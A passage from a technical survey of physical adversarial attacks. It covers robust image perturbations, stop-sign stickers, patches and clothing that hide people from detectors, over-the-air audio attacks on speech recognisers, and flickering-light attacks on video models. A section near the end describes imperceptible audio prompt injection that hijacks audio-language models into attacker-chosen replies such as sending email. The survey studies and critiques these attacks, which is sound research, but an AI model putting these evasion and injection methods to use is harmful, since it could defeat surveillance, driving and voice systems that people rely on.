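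About a week later, Athalye (2017) replied in *Robust adversarial inputs*, a post on OpenAI's website. He first confirmed that ordinary adversarial examples are fragile. He had altered a picture of a cat so that a classifier labelled it a desktop computer, but enlarging the picture by 0.2% restored the correct label. He then optimised the perturbation over many randomly rescaled, rotated and shifted copies of the picture, which produced a single image that the classifier still got wrong under all of these changes.

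Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, called the method expectation over transformation (EOT). In the notation used so far, the attacker's problem is:

maximise 𝔼ₜ[ L(f(t(x, δ)), y) ] over all δ in P

Here t(x, δ) is the image the model receives when a camera captures an object x carrying the perturbation δ under conditions t, and 𝔼ₜ is the average over conditions, weighted by how often the attacker expects each to occur. At each step, the attacker draws a few conditions at random, simulates the capture under each, backpropagates through the network and the simulation, and moves δ along the average gradient.

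A made-up model with two pixels shows how this changes the best attack. Its score is 1 + 3a − b, where a and b are the changes that reach the first and second pixels. A positive score means the correct class, so the model classifies the clean image, which scores 1, correctly. The attacker wants the lowest possible score and may change each pixel by at most 1. Capture keeps the printed pattern half the time and swaps the two pixels the other half.

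| Printed pattern | Score if kept | Score if swapped | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best for a single view (−1, +1) | −3 | +5 | +1 |
| EOT (−1, −1) | −1 | −1 | −1 |

An attacker who considers only the first view uses the weights 3 and −1, and so lowers the first pixel and raises the second. If capture then swaps the pixels, both changes make the model more certain of the right answer than it was without an attack. With EOT, the attacker averages the weights for the two views, (3, −1) and (−1, 3), to get (1, 1), and so lowers both pixels. This attack is weaker on the first view, but it causes an error in both views.

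Because EOT maximises an average, it doesn't guarantee success in every view. If capture kept the pattern 80% of the time, the single-view pattern would have the better average, −1.4 against −1, and EOT would choose it even though it fails whenever the pixels are swapped. Below 75%, EOT would choose the other pattern. The result therefore depends on the attacker's guess about how often each condition occurs, and on any conditions the attacker forgets to include.

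### The 3D-printed turtle

Athalye and colleagues first tested EOT on flat images. They altered 1,000 photographs to make a classifier assign each one to a randomly chosen target class, then simulated 1,000 views of each with random scale, rotation, brightness, noise and position. On average, the classifier chose the target class in 96.4% of these views.

For solid objects, they included a 3D renderer in the transformation t. Once the pose and lighting are fixed, each pixel of the rendered picture is a weighted sum of points on the object's coloured surface plus a constant, so the gradient is easy to compute. The renderer has to work out new weights for every pose, so to save time they reused up to 80% of each batch of 40 poses in the next step. They tried 20 random target labels on each of ten digital models, including a dog, a sofa and a taxi. The classifier gave the target label in 83.4%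 of views on average, though the rate varied widely between objects.

They then printed two objects in colour and took 100 photographs of each while walking around it and moving it up and down.

| Object and target | Target class | Another wrong class | Correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle, as "rifle" | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball, as "espresso" | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time. When it didn't assign altered prints to the target class, it often gave them a related label, such as "revolver" or "holster" for the turtle.

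The 3D printer's colours varied between prints, so a fixed colour correction like that of Sharif and colleagues would have been unreliable. Athalye and colleagues instead included the colour error in t. In the simulation, they multiplied each colour channel by a random factor between 0.7 and 1.3 and the overall brightness by a factor between 0.5 and 2, and added smaller random shifts and noise. The optimiser then had to find a pattern that tolerated all these variations.

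An attack that must tolerate more varied conditions usually needs a larger perturbation. EOT gives no guarantee for conditions outside the simulated range. The turtle's simulated camera distance varied by only 20%, from 2.5 to 3.0 units, while Lu and colleagues had tripled the camera distance. The turtle showed that an attack can survive a change of angle, but it was weaker evidence that an attack can survive a change of distance.

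### Stop signs

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, tested distance more directly by putting black and white stickers on a real stop sign. They doubted that simulation could capture every physical effect, so they averaged over real photographs of signs from different distances and angles as well as over synthetic changes such as random cropping. To keep the perturbation off the background, they multiplied it by a mask M, a grid with ones where a sticker may go and zeros everywhere else. Their attacker minimises:

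λ·‖M·δ‖ + NPS(δ) + 𝔼ᵢ[ L(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), t) ]

The first term, weighted by λ, keeps the change small. Tᵢ rotates and scales the stickers to match the sign in photograph xᵢ, and t is the target class, here a 45 mph speed limit.

To decide where to put the stickers, the researchers first optimised a perturbation over the whole sign, with a penalty that favoured changing few pixels. The pixels that still changed showed where the classifier was most vulnerable. They placed a mask over those areas, in shapes that looked like graffiti, and optimised again within it.

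They photographed the sign at 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet and up to 60 degrees off centre. With one sticker design, the classifier chose the speed limit in all 15, though sometimes by a thin margin. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, it gave the speed limit a probability of 0.37 and the stop sign 0.31. A second design, which spelled out words like real graffiti, worked in two thirds of the photographs. They also filmed the first design from a car approaching at up to 20 mph from about 250 feet away. The classifier chose the speed limit in 84.8% of the sampled frames, enough to win a majority vote across frames, which Lu and colleagues had relied on.

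Eykholt and colleagues built this classifier, which could recognise only 17 kinds of sign. They also cut the sign out of every frame by hand, whereas on a real road a detector would have to find it. They then resized the sign before classification, so the classifier always got a well-centred sign, and distance mattered mainly because it reduced detail. With partly random cropping, the targeted success rate fell to about 70%.

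*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (October 2017) made that objection in its title. According to the short history in *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), Lu and colleagues had tested the new stop signs on leading detectors, which still recognised them. By December, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017) claimed the first adversarial examples that did fool detectors, and Eykholt and colleagues reported that an extended version of their method had fooled YOLO. The objection was correct for single-view attacks but didn't hold for attacks designed for many views.

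### A patch for any scene

The turtle and the stop sign each needed a pattern made for that object. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, wanted a sticker that would work next to anything. They extended the EOT average to cover the scene as well:

maximise 𝔼[ log Pr(t | A(p, x, l, s)) ] over all patches p

A is the image produced by pasting patch p into photograph x at location l, after a random rotation and change of size s. The attacker averages over x, l and s. There is no bound ε, because the patch replaces the pixels it covers.

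In the best-known demonstration, a classifier labelled a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence, but "toaster" with 99% confidence when there was a printed patch beside it. Brown and colleagues also pasted patches into 400 test photographs at each of several sizes, with a picture of a real toaster as a control. The patches worked far better than the toaster picture, so the classifier wasn't just recognising a second object. Brown and colleagues argue that a classifier trained to give one label per image learns to pick out the most salient object, and that the patch is more salient to the network than any real object.

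The printed patch worked less well on a phone app that was not used in the optimisation. It had some effect only when it filled a large part of the image. The researchers had not included a printability penalty, which they thought might explain the weaker result, although the app's unknown model could equally be the cause.

### Hiding a person from a detector

Since a detector labels each object separately, Brown and colleagues expected it to report a toaster and still label the banana correctly. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) describes a later patch by Liu and colleagues that can go anywhere in a picture and makes a detector miss every object in it. In digital form, the patch cut YOLO's mean average precision from 65.70% to 0.02%.

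To hide one person, an attacker can minimise the highest confidence among the candidate boxes that cover that person, averaged over photographs and capture conditions. Each gradient step lowers the confidence of the strongest box, which may change from step to step. Thys and colleagues made patches of this general kind in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019). YOLO did not detect a person who held one, printed on cardboard, in front of their body.

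People vary much more in appearance than stop signs do, so a patch of this kind has to work across differences in clothes, build and posture. It also has to face the camera. *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (2022) points out that earlier patches failed when the wearer turned away, so its method, AdvTexture, covers the whole garment with a pattern. Some of the pattern is then visible from every angle, but the attacker can't know which part the camera will see, so every part has to work by itself.

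The method first trains a network to generate patterns, then uses toroidal cropping to search for the best pattern the network can produce. Toroidal cropping treats the pattern as a tile whose opposite edges join. If the tile is 100 pixels wide, a 60-pixel crop that starts at column 70 takes columns 70 to 99 and then columns 0 to 29. By optimising over random crops, the attacker gets a tile that a printer can repeat over any length of cloth without a seam or a weak spot. In EOT terms, the crop position is one more random condition in t.

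Cloth also stretches and folds. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) describes the usual way to model this, a thin plate spline. The attacker marks a few control points on the flat pattern and moves each by a small random amount. The spline is the smoothest deformation of the pattern that carries every point to its new position. Optimising over many such deformations favours patterns that still work when the fabric creases. However, a flat warp doesn't account for cloth hidden behind an arm or for the way a shirt curves around the body.

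*Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* (Hu, Chu and colleagues, 2023) puts the clothes on a 3D model and deforms them there. The attacker can then render the figure from any side, as Athalye and colleagues did with their 3D-printed turtle. To keep the clothes from attracting attention, Hu and colleagues restricted the pattern to camouflage, a method they call AdvCaT. They scattered points over the fabric and gave each one the area nearest to it, which produces irregular patches of colour. Choosing from a fixed set of colours has no gradient for an optimiser to follow, so they replaced the choice with a smooth approximation called Gumbel-softmax. They had the patterns printed on fabric and sewn into T-shirts and trousers, and report high success rates against several detectors.

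### What still degrades after printing

Colour is still a problem ten years after the printed glasses. *TRAP* (2026) attacks models that control robots from camera images and written instructions, and reports that a patch optimised only digitally generally loses its effect once printed. Its remedy is similar to the colour table of Sharif and colleagues. The researchers print a board of colours, photograph it, and train a small neural network to predict how each digital colour will look to the camera. They then apply these predictions to the patch during optimisation.

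Such a calibration is specific to one printer, one camera and one kind of light. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) cites research on in-camera processing which found that differences between cameras strongly affect whether a patch works. An attacker who doesn't know which camera will record the patch would have to average over many cameras and, by Athalye and colleagues' reasoning, would probably need a larger or more visible pattern.

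Changes in viewpoint can also make patches fail, even though EOT is now routine. According to *AdvScene* (2026), EOT, masks and penalties for roughness and unprintable colours improve how attackers make a patch, but the effect of a placed patch still depends on the camera's path, the distance, the target's pose and the surroundings. A success rate averaged over a few photographs can hide this variation. *AdvScene* instead reconstructs a real scene digitally and tests one fixed patch in it while varying the view in a controlled way.

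It is hard to measure how much of a pattern's effect is lost between simulation and print. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (September 2026) studied decals on vehicles seen from almost directly above, using only colours within the range it had measured for real inks. The success rate in simulation was only 12.1%. The physical trials, which used die-cast model cars under indoor lighting, were so few that they could only put an upper bound of 13.3% on the real rate. Because the simulated rate falls below that bound, the experiment can neither show a loss nor rule one out.

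The same study found that part of the apparent effect came from having an object of that size on the vehicle, whatever its pattern. A trial without a plain decal of equal size would have overstated the attack's effect, because a blank sticker also causes some of the errors.

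## Making audio perturbations survive a room and a microphone

Carlini and Wagner tested their attack on DeepSpeech with 1,000 phrases chosen at random from a speech dataset. When they fed the altered files directly to the network, it produced the intended phrase every time. Yakura and Sakuma (*Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, 2018) report that the same method failed completely when the audio was played through a loudspeaker and recorded with a microphone.

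Playing an audio file through a loudspeaker and recording it with a microphone changes the sound in at least four ways. The loudspeaker reproduces some frequencies more strongly than others and some not at all, and the microphone has its own limits. Walls and furniture add echoes. Background noise and equipment hiss mask the quietest details. Playback also shifts the timing by an unknown amount. Many recognisers cut sound into overlapping frames of about 20 milliseconds, and the attacker can't tell where the first frame will begin, so a perturbation fitted to one set of frames may be divided at different points.

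### Playback as convolution

If someone plays a single click in a room, a microphone records the click and then a series of weaker copies that have bounced off the walls. This recording is the room impulse response, a list of numbers written h. Every sample in a sound file acts like a click of its own size and sets off its own series of echoes, and the microphone records the sum. The operation is called convolution and written with an asterisk:

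(δ * h)ₙ = Σₘ δₘ · hₙ₋ₘ

For example, a perturbation of two samples, (1, −1), might play in a room with the response (1, 0.5). The direct sound arrives at full strength, and one echo follows a sample later at half strength.

| | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sample and its echo | 1 | 0.5 | |
| Second sample and its echo | | −1 | −0.5 |
| Recorded | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The perturbation (1, −1) therefore arrives as (1, −0.5, −0.5). The drop from the first sample to the second shrinks from 2 to 1.5, and the extra third sample overlaps whatever sound comes next.

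Moving the microphone slightly can make a pattern arrive three times as strong. If the attacker plays 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on in this room, each sample is added to an echo of the opposite sign, and the pattern arrives at half strength. If the microphone moves so that the echo travels about two centimetres further and arrives one sample later, the response becomes (1, 0, 0.5). Each sample is then added to an echo of its own sign, and the pattern arrives at 1.5 times its original strength. A pattern that changes slowly from sample to sample arrives at about 1.5 times its original strength in both positions.

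Real responses are much longer. A room's reverberation time is the time a sound takes to fall by 60 decibels, to a thousandth of its original pressure. At 16,000 samples a second, a reverberation time of 0.4 seconds means a response of about 6,400 numbers. These numbers depend on the room's size, materials and furniture, the people in it, and the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone, so an attacker can rarely know them in advance.

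Convolution is easy to include in an attack, however, because the slope of each recorded sample with respect to each played sample is one of the numbers in h. In *IMPERIO*, Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020) added the convolution to a speech recogniser as an extra first layer, so backpropagation carried the gradient through the simulated room to the sound file. They removed the layer for testing, when a real room took its place.

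### Averaging over rooms

Since the attacker doesn't know h, the obvious step is to apply EOT to sound, with rooms in place of camera angles:

minimise 𝔼[ L(f((x + δ) * h + n), t) ] over all δ in P

Here t is the phrase the attacker wants, n is random background noise, and the average runs over many room responses and noises.

Averaged over the two microphone positions above, the slow pattern arrives at 1.5 times its original strength and the fast one at 1.0 times, so EOT favours the slow pattern if the recogniser is equally sensitive to both.

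Researchers have obtained the responses in different ways. Yakura and Sakuma took 615 recorded responses from existing databases. Schönherr and colleagues simulated box-shaped rooms with random dimensions, positions and reverberation times, drawing a new room every ten gradient steps. Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, simulated more than 700 variants of one furnished room and summed the loss over all of them at every step.

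Optimising an attack over more rooms makes it succeed far more often, at least in simulation. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi, 2023) compared fixed pools of simulated room responses with new responses generated at every step. Attacks optimised on a pool of 32 produced the exact target phrase in 14–18% of simulated tests. The rate rose to 46–48% with a pool of 128 and to 86% with new responses at every step.

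The same average also covers the other three distortions. Yakura and Sakuma restricted the perturbation to frequencies between 1,000 and 4,000 Hz, which their equipment distorted less, and added random noise during optimisation. Protopopov padded the sound with random lengths of silence so that the frame boundaries fell in a different place each time.

Yakura and Sakuma also tested their method with parts removed. Without room responses, the frequency limit and the noise together still produced attacks that worked when played, but the perturbation needed more than 20 times as much power. An attacker can apparently make up for not knowing the echoes by making the perturbation louder, but that also makes it easier to notice.

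### Masking

People can't hear every sound that a microphone records. A loud tone hides quieter sounds at nearby frequencies, an effect called psychoacoustic masking, which MP3 compression uses to decide what to throw away. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, used it to decide where to put a perturbation. For each short stretch of the original recording, they computed a threshold θ(k), the level below which listeners would not notice an added sound at frequency k. They then added a penalty to the attacker's objective:

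average over all k of max( p(k) − θ(k), 0 )

Here p(k) is the level of the perturbation at frequency k, in decibels. If a loud vowel raises the threshold at some frequency to 50 decibels, a perturbation of 48 decibels adds no penalty. In the pause after the word, the threshold might fall to 10 decibels, and the same perturbation would add a penalty of 38. A bound on the size of each sample is the same during the vowel and the pause.

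Qin and colleagues tested this on audio files against Lingvo, a neural speech recogniser. They used 1,000 recordings, each with a different full-sentence target, and all 1,000 attacks succeeded. They then asked people recruited online whether individual clips contained background noise. Listeners said yes for 19% of the original recordings, 23% of the masked attacks and 66% of attacks made with Carlini and Wagner's method.

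None of those masked attacks worked in simulated rooms. Qin and colleagues made another set by averaging over 1,000 simulated rooms, and tested 100 examples in 100 new rooms drawn from the same distribution. About 63% produced the exact target sentence, but listeners now heard noise in all of them. Adding the masking penalty to this robust attack lowered the success rate to about 50%, and listeners still heard noise in 83% of clips, compared with 6% of clean ones. The 50% figure covers only the 81% of robust examples that could be refined in this way. If the rest count as failures, the rate is about 40%.

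Making a perturbation hard to hear conflicts with making it survive playback, because masking hides added sound only near frequencies where the original is already loud, and only up to a certain level. To survive playback, the perturbation needs enough energy to get through every plausible room, at frequencies the loudspeaker can reproduce, whether or not the original is loud there. Background noise also covers the least audible parts of the perturbation first.

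Qin and colleagues point out that a room scales the speech and the perturbation by the same factor at each frequency, so a perturbation masked by speech in the file should stay roughly masked when played aloud. This holds as long as most of the echo arrives within one analysis window, about an eighth of a second. In a very echoey room, the perturbation could last longer than the word masking it and become audible.

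### Forcing an exact transcript

The table shows how often five white-box attacks produced the attacker's exact phrase, and what each claim rests on.

| Study | Examples | Rooms | Equipment | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yakura and Sakuma | 2 music clips, 3 phrases | 1 meeting room | 1 loudspeaker, 1 radio, 1 microphone | 100% of plays, for selected examples |
| Qin and colleagues | 100 recordings | 100 simulated | None | 63–65%, or 50% with masking |
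| Schönherr and colleagues | 20 per condition | 1 laboratory, 3 other rooms | Loudspeaker and microphone | 0 to 5 of 20 examples |
| Ettenhofer and colleagues | 50 recordings, 4 phrases | 1 small office | 1 loudspeaker, 1 microphone | None, or 8.4% after tuning to the room |
| Protopopov | 8 versions of the attack | Not described | 1 portable loudspeaker, 1 laptop | 0 to 4 of 10 plays |

Yakura and Sakuma's 100% success rate needs the most careful interpretation. They hid the phrases "hello world", "open the door" and "ok google" in four-second clips of a Bach cello suite and a pop song, and recorded them half a metre from the loudspeaker. For each combination of clip and phrase, they played 500 intermediate versions ten times each, which took more than 18 hours. They then reported the version with the least added noise among those that succeeded every time through both the loudspeaker and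 an FM radio.

The 100% success rate is probably too high, because it appears to come from the same playbacks used to select the winning versions. A version with a true success rate of 80% has only about a 1% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row, but among 500 such versions, about six would do so. Someone attacking a stranger's device also couldn't spend 18 hours testing in the room.

The perturbations were also loud. For "ok google" in the Bach clip, the added sound had almost as much power as the music. Between 32% and 56% of listeners, depending on the clip, noticed something abnormal, although none of them heard the target phrase. People compared the result to a bad phone line or to birds in the background. This may be good enough for an attacker if listeners blame the noise on the loudspeaker.

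Schönherr and colleagues tested more rooms and did not use rehearsals. They attacked Kaldi, a widely used open-source recogniser that combines a neural network with an older search method. In a laboratory with adjustable reverberation time, up to 5 of 20 examples produced the exact phrase in at least one of five plays at 0.42 seconds, and no more than 2 did at 0.65 seconds. The same method produced 2 successes out of 20 in a lecture room, 1 in a meeting room and 1 in an office. When the direct path from loudspeaker to microphone was blocked, the only success was in the office, where one example worked from a loudspeaker outside the open door. With masking, at most 2 of 20 examples succeeded in the laboratory.

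They argue that low success rates offer little protection, since an attacker can compute many examples and keep the most robust, and only one has to work. This is a fair point about a patient attacker, but the results varied with the room. An attacker who can't test in the victim's room can't be sure that the example that works best in another room will also work best there.

It is also unclear whether knowing the room helps. Schönherr and colleagues concluded that attacks averaged over arbitrary rooms clearly outperform attacks fitted to the laboratory. Average word error rates against the target phrase support this conclusion for speech, music and birdsong, but each method produced six exact matches among the 60 examples.

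Ettenhofer and colleagues found the opposite, and their results are the strongest evidence against trusting simulated rooms. In simulation, their two room-trained attacks had average word error rates of 37% and 26% against the target phrase. In a small office, with the microphone half a metre from the loudspeaker, the rates were about 95% and 97%, and no playback was transcribed as the exact phrase. They then narrowed the range of simulated reverberation times until it seemed to match the office. For the phrase "please open the door", the error rate fell to 75%, and 8.4% of playbacks matched it exactly. Two of the 50 recordings matched every time and made up roughly half of the exact matches.

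They suspect that their simulation left out something important, perhaps the way the loudspeaker and microphone colour the sound. Yakura and Sakuma's results fit this, since none of their attacks worked without the frequency limit. Other results are more optimistic. Ettenhofer and colleagues cite *Metamorph* (2020), which reported success at up to six metres without a line of sight.

Protopopov's study, published in March 2026, found the same pattern on Wav2Vec2, a newer open-source recogniser. The best version of the attack produced the exact target transcript in 4 of 10 plays, with an average word error rate of 9%. Without simulated rooms, it never succeeded and the error rate was 87%, so the rooms clearly helped. Leaving out the filter that imitates the loudspeaker and microphone gave 2 successes in 10, and leaving out the random silences gave 1. With only ten plays of each recording,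 these last two drops could be chance.

Protopopov was surprised that masking seemed to make the attack more robust. The attack succeeded in 4 in 10 plays with a small masking penalty and in none without it. But the penalised version took 11.5 hours to compute, compared with one hour for the other, so the extra optimisation may explain the improvement. Listeners could still hear the perturbation as noise, and Protopopov gave up on stronger masking because the number of steps required grew exponentially.

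The program raised the penalty only after the attack had produced the exact phrase in every simulated room. The unpenalised recording should therefore have succeeded in more than 700 simulated rooms, yet it failed in all ten real plays.

Some over-the-air attacks avoid the problem by starting from the spoken command. Schönherr and colleagues describe a 2019 black-box attack on speech recognition and speaker recognition (identifying who is talking), in which Abdullah and colleagues distorted a recording of the command until people who didn't know its content could no longer understand it. The distorted recording keeps much of the original speech, which presumably helps it survive being played in a room, but listeners can often make out the words once they know what to expect.

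### Garbled transcripts and the clean replay control

Making a transcript wrong is much easier than making it match a chosen target word for word. If each target word is transcribed correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, a four-word command comes out exactly right in 41% of plays and a ten-word sentence in 11%. A garbled transcript can ruin captions or stop a voice command from working, but an attacker who wants to unlock a door needs the transcript to contain that command.

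The strongest recent result from a real room is of this untargeted kind. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, did not add noise to the recording. They used one pretrained network, E, to convert speech into features that represent its sounds, changed the features slightly, and used a second network, a vocoder V, to turn them back into audio:

altered recording = V(E(x) + δ)

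The perturbation δ was chosen to raise the loss of a small version of Whisper, OpenAI's open speech recogniser, and the attack relied on transfer to work on other models. Ten volunteers who transcribed the altered files got only about 5% of the words wrong.

For the physical test, the researchers used 100 English utterances from three speakers. They played them indoors through a loudspeaker at a fixed volume, recorded them with smartphones facing the loudspeaker, and passed the recordings to the recogniser. The word error rate was 78.23%, compared with 7.45% for the unaltered speech played in the same way.

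The error rate for clean speech is needed to interpret the 78%, because playback alone causes errors, and a cheap loudspeaker in an echoey room can cause many. If clean speech had had a word error rate of 70% after playback, the attack would have added only about 8 percentage points, and playback would have caused most of the errors. The clean rate was much lower than that, so about 71 points come from the researchers' changes to the recordings before playing them.

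The vocoder completely resynthesized the altered speech but not the clean speech, so the control does not separate the effect of δ from the effect of the vocoder in a room. Replaying speech that had gone through the vocoder without an attack would have separated them. When tested directly as files, audio made without the attack's loss had an error rate of only 6.6%, so the vocoder probably doesn't explain the errors, but nobody played that audio through the loudspeaker.

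The 78% isn't comparable with Ettenhofer and colleagues' 95%, because the first counts errors against what the speaker said and the second counts them against the phrase the attacker wanted. Liao and colleagues describe their test as preliminary and leave other rooms, distances, volumes and background noise to future work.

### Audio-language models

Audio-language models take sound and text together, reply in text or speech, and can sometimes operate other software. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered audio clips so that such a model would give a reply the attacker chose, such as a refusal or a command to send an email, whatever the user had asked about the clip. They call this prompt injection, but it is also evasion, because a careful listener would hear no instruction in the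 clip. They hid the change by convolving the clip with a learned pattern that sounds like natural reverberation.

Average success rates on 13 models ranged from 79% to 96% for user requests not used in the optimisation. The researchers also computed audio on open models and submitted it to three commercial voice agents from Microsoft Azure and Mistral AI. Success rates on these agents ranged from 14% to 98%, depending on the agent and the target reply.

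In these tests the models received the audio as data, with no loudspeaker or microphone in between. A real room would convolve the clip a second time, with echoes the attacker had not chosen. The reported rates do not show how much of the effect would remain.

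## Attacks on video recognition

A video classifier processing a live camera feed slides a window along the stream and labels one clip at a time. The window usually moves by less than its own length, so the same frame may come tenth in one clip and first in the next. An attacker who shows the camera a changing pattern does not know when the model's input will begin, and an attacker who plays sound in a room has the same problem. The object and the camera also move, so even an unchanging printed pattern appears to the model at a different position, size and shape from frame to frame.

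### Unknown starting frames

Li, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems*, measured how much an attack depends on the clip's starting frame. They attacked C3D, a network that takes 16 frames at a time, and computed perturbations for the same frame at different positions in the clip. The perturbations for a frame in fifth and ninth place had a correlation of only 0.39, and for some pairs of positions the correlation was as low as 0.17. A perturbation fitted to one starting frame therefore lost much of its effect when the clip started at another.

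Their remedy applies the idea of EOT to time. Let Roll(δ, τ) be the perturbation after its last τ frames have moved to the front. The attacker repeats δ in a loop and solves:

maximise 𝔼[ L(f(x + Roll(δ, τ)), y) ] over all δ in S

The average runs over shifts τ and over many training videos x, because the attacker can't see the footage in advance. A single perturbation meant to work on any video is called universal.

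A made-up linear model with three frames shows what the shifts do. Its score is 1 + 3a − c, where a and c are the brightness changes in the first and third frames. The second frame has no effect. Each change may be at most 1, and a negative score means an error.

| Pattern | Expected start | Shifted by one frame | Shifted by two frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to one start (−1, 0, +1) | −3 | 4 | 2 |
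| Constant (−1, −1, −1) | −1 | −1 | −1 |

In a linear model, every frame has the same weight when averaged over all shifts, so the best pattern doesn't change over time. Li and colleagues found something similar in deep networks, which aren't linear. On a dataset of everyday activities, the frames of their optimised perturbation looked alike, and repeating a single pattern worked about as well. Changing the pattern between frames helped more with some hand gestures. For "shaking hand", a changing pattern caused errors in 79.03% of clips, against 70.92% for a repeated one.

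The researchers also wanted to hide one action while keeping the others correctly classified, since a shop's camera that mislabelled everything would attract attention. They added a second term to the objective that rewarded correct labels for all other actions. Without this term, a universal perturbation caused errors on 84.01% of clips of the target action but left only 45.2% of other clips correctly classified. Adding the term raised the share of other clips correctly classified to 88.03%, with an error rate of 84.49% on the target action.

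The next table gives the error rate on the target action, averaged over all possible starting frames.

| Target action | Optimised for one start | Optimised for all starts |
|---|---|---|
| Applying lipstick | 68.26% | 84.00% |
| Sliding hand right | 52.42% | 85.14% |
| Shaking hand | 57.78% | 79.03% |

These were digital attacks. Li and colleagues assumed the attacker knew the model's internals and could intercept the video stream or install malware. The perturbations were faint patterns across the whole frame, which would be very hard to produce by changing the scene in front of a camera.

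### Flickering light

Light is an easier way to reach every pixel. In *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks*, Pony, Naeh and Mannor (2020) added the same colour offset to every pixel in a frame, as a lamp might, and varied the offset between frames. Their main target, I3D, takes 90 frames, so the attacker chooses 270 numbers, compared with about 13.5 million pixel values in the clip. The flicker is also slower than the one Sayles and colleagues used to draw bands within a single image.

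The optimiser penalised both the size of the offsets and abrupt changes between frames. Smoothness mattered more to viewers than offset size. Of two successful patterns for a juggling video, Pony and colleagues judged the smoother one less noticeable, although its average offset was 7.45% of the brightness range, compared with 2.97% for the other.

Patterns made for individual videos fooled I3D every time, with an average offset of about 1%. A universal pattern fooled it on 93.0% of videos, but with an average offset of 15.5%. A universal pattern also optimised over random starting frames fooled it on 83.1% of videos, with an average offset of 18.0%.

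With each offset capped at 20% of the range, a control that switched randomly between the strongest values caused errors on 48.0% of videos, compared with 93.0% for the universal pattern. Much of the damage at that strength therefore came from flicker itself. With a 5% cap, the rates were 12.2% for random flicker and 26.2% for the universal pattern.

For the physical demonstration, Pony and colleagues controlled a coloured LED bulb over Wi-Fi while someone performed actions in front of a camera. They set the bulb's normal brightness to about half its maximum, so that it could add or remove light, and corrected for differences between the bulb's colours and the camera's. In one example, I3D labelled ironing as drawing. The wrong label appeared only after a delay, because the model's 90-frame memory (3.6 seconds at this camera's frame rate) first had to fill with flickering frames.

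Pony and colleagues published example videos and a plot of the model's probabilities, but no success rate for the bulb; the 83.1% is a digital result. The demonstration shows the attack can work in a room, but a measured rate would also need trials with a randomly flickering bulb. The universal pattern was visible, though the researchers suggest people might not connect a flickering light with an attack.

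### When fooling single frames isn't enough

Many systems detect objects in each frame and use a tracker to link the detections over time, rather than classifying whole clips. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, studied trackers of the kind used in autonomous driving. At 30 frames a second, a tracker with typical settings deletes an object only after 60 frames without a matching detection, and adds a new one only after it has been detected in six frames. An occasional missed detection therefore doesn't make it lose an object.

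If an attack hides an object in 98% of frames and frames are independent, it has about a 30% chance of hiding the object in 60 frames in a row. At 90%, the chance is about 0.2%. These figures are only rough, because neighbouring frames look alike and the attack's failures therefore cluster. Hiding a sign in most frames is also not enough if the car remembers signs it has already detected.

But an attacker who understands the tracker may need far fewer frames. Jia and colleagues erased an object's box and created a similar one slightly to the side. The tracker matched the shifted box to the same object and estimated that it was moving sideways. When the attack stopped, the tracker kept following the false path for up to two seconds, and it could take another six frames to pick up the real object again. Attacking three consecutive frames succeeded nearly 100% of the time, compared with at most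 25% for attacks that only hid the object. Jia and colleagues tested this by altering the files of 20 recorded driving clips. A per-frame success rate can therefore overstate or understate an attack's effect on the whole system.

When a model takes a whole clip as input, a digital attacker can try to make the frames inconsistent with one another. *Breaking Temporal Consistency* (2023) makes the perturbations in different frames dissimilar, and *From Pretrain to Pain* (2025) makes the features that the model computes from neighbouring frames dissimilar. A printed pattern can't be changed from frame to frame, and it has to stay effective while movement changes how it looks.

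### A printed texture that follows the object

Du, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *A motional but temporally consistent physical video examples*, made patches to attack action recognition. They tracked where the patch would appear in each frame and combined the gradients from all frames to update one pattern. They reported a 77.5% success rate against a real-time action recogniser. They claimed this was the first physical attack on action recognition, but Pony and colleagues had already demonstrated one using a light bulb.

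In *Across Viewpoints and Time* (October 2026), Xia, Ding and colleagues set a harder goal, which was to make a single texture work on many different videos and on camera movements the attacker had never seen. They attacked models that recognise actions and models that anticipate the next action from the frames so far. Some of these models are called world models because they learn to predict how a scene will develop. The method is called TARA (trajectory-aware adversarial alignment and refinement attack).

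For each training video, an annotator chose a flat surface on an object, and software tracked it from frame to frame. Each frame then has a homography H, a 3-by-3 matrix that describes how perspective distorts the flat texture, and a mask M that marks which of its pixels are visible, for instance when a hand covers part of it. The altered frame is:

(1 − M)·x + M·W(δ)

W(δ) is the texture after H moves and distorts it. A clip's trajectory is the sequence of all H and M in the clip. EOT usually draws each view independently, whereas a trajectory keeps the views in the order a moving camera would record them.

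Averaging over trajectories creates a further difficulty, because the change to the texture that helps on one video may hurt on another. TARA therefore starts with an alignment stage. Let aᵢ be the model's internal representation of attacked video i, cᵢ its representation of the same video without the texture, and s the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. For every pair of videos i and j, the optimiser reduces:

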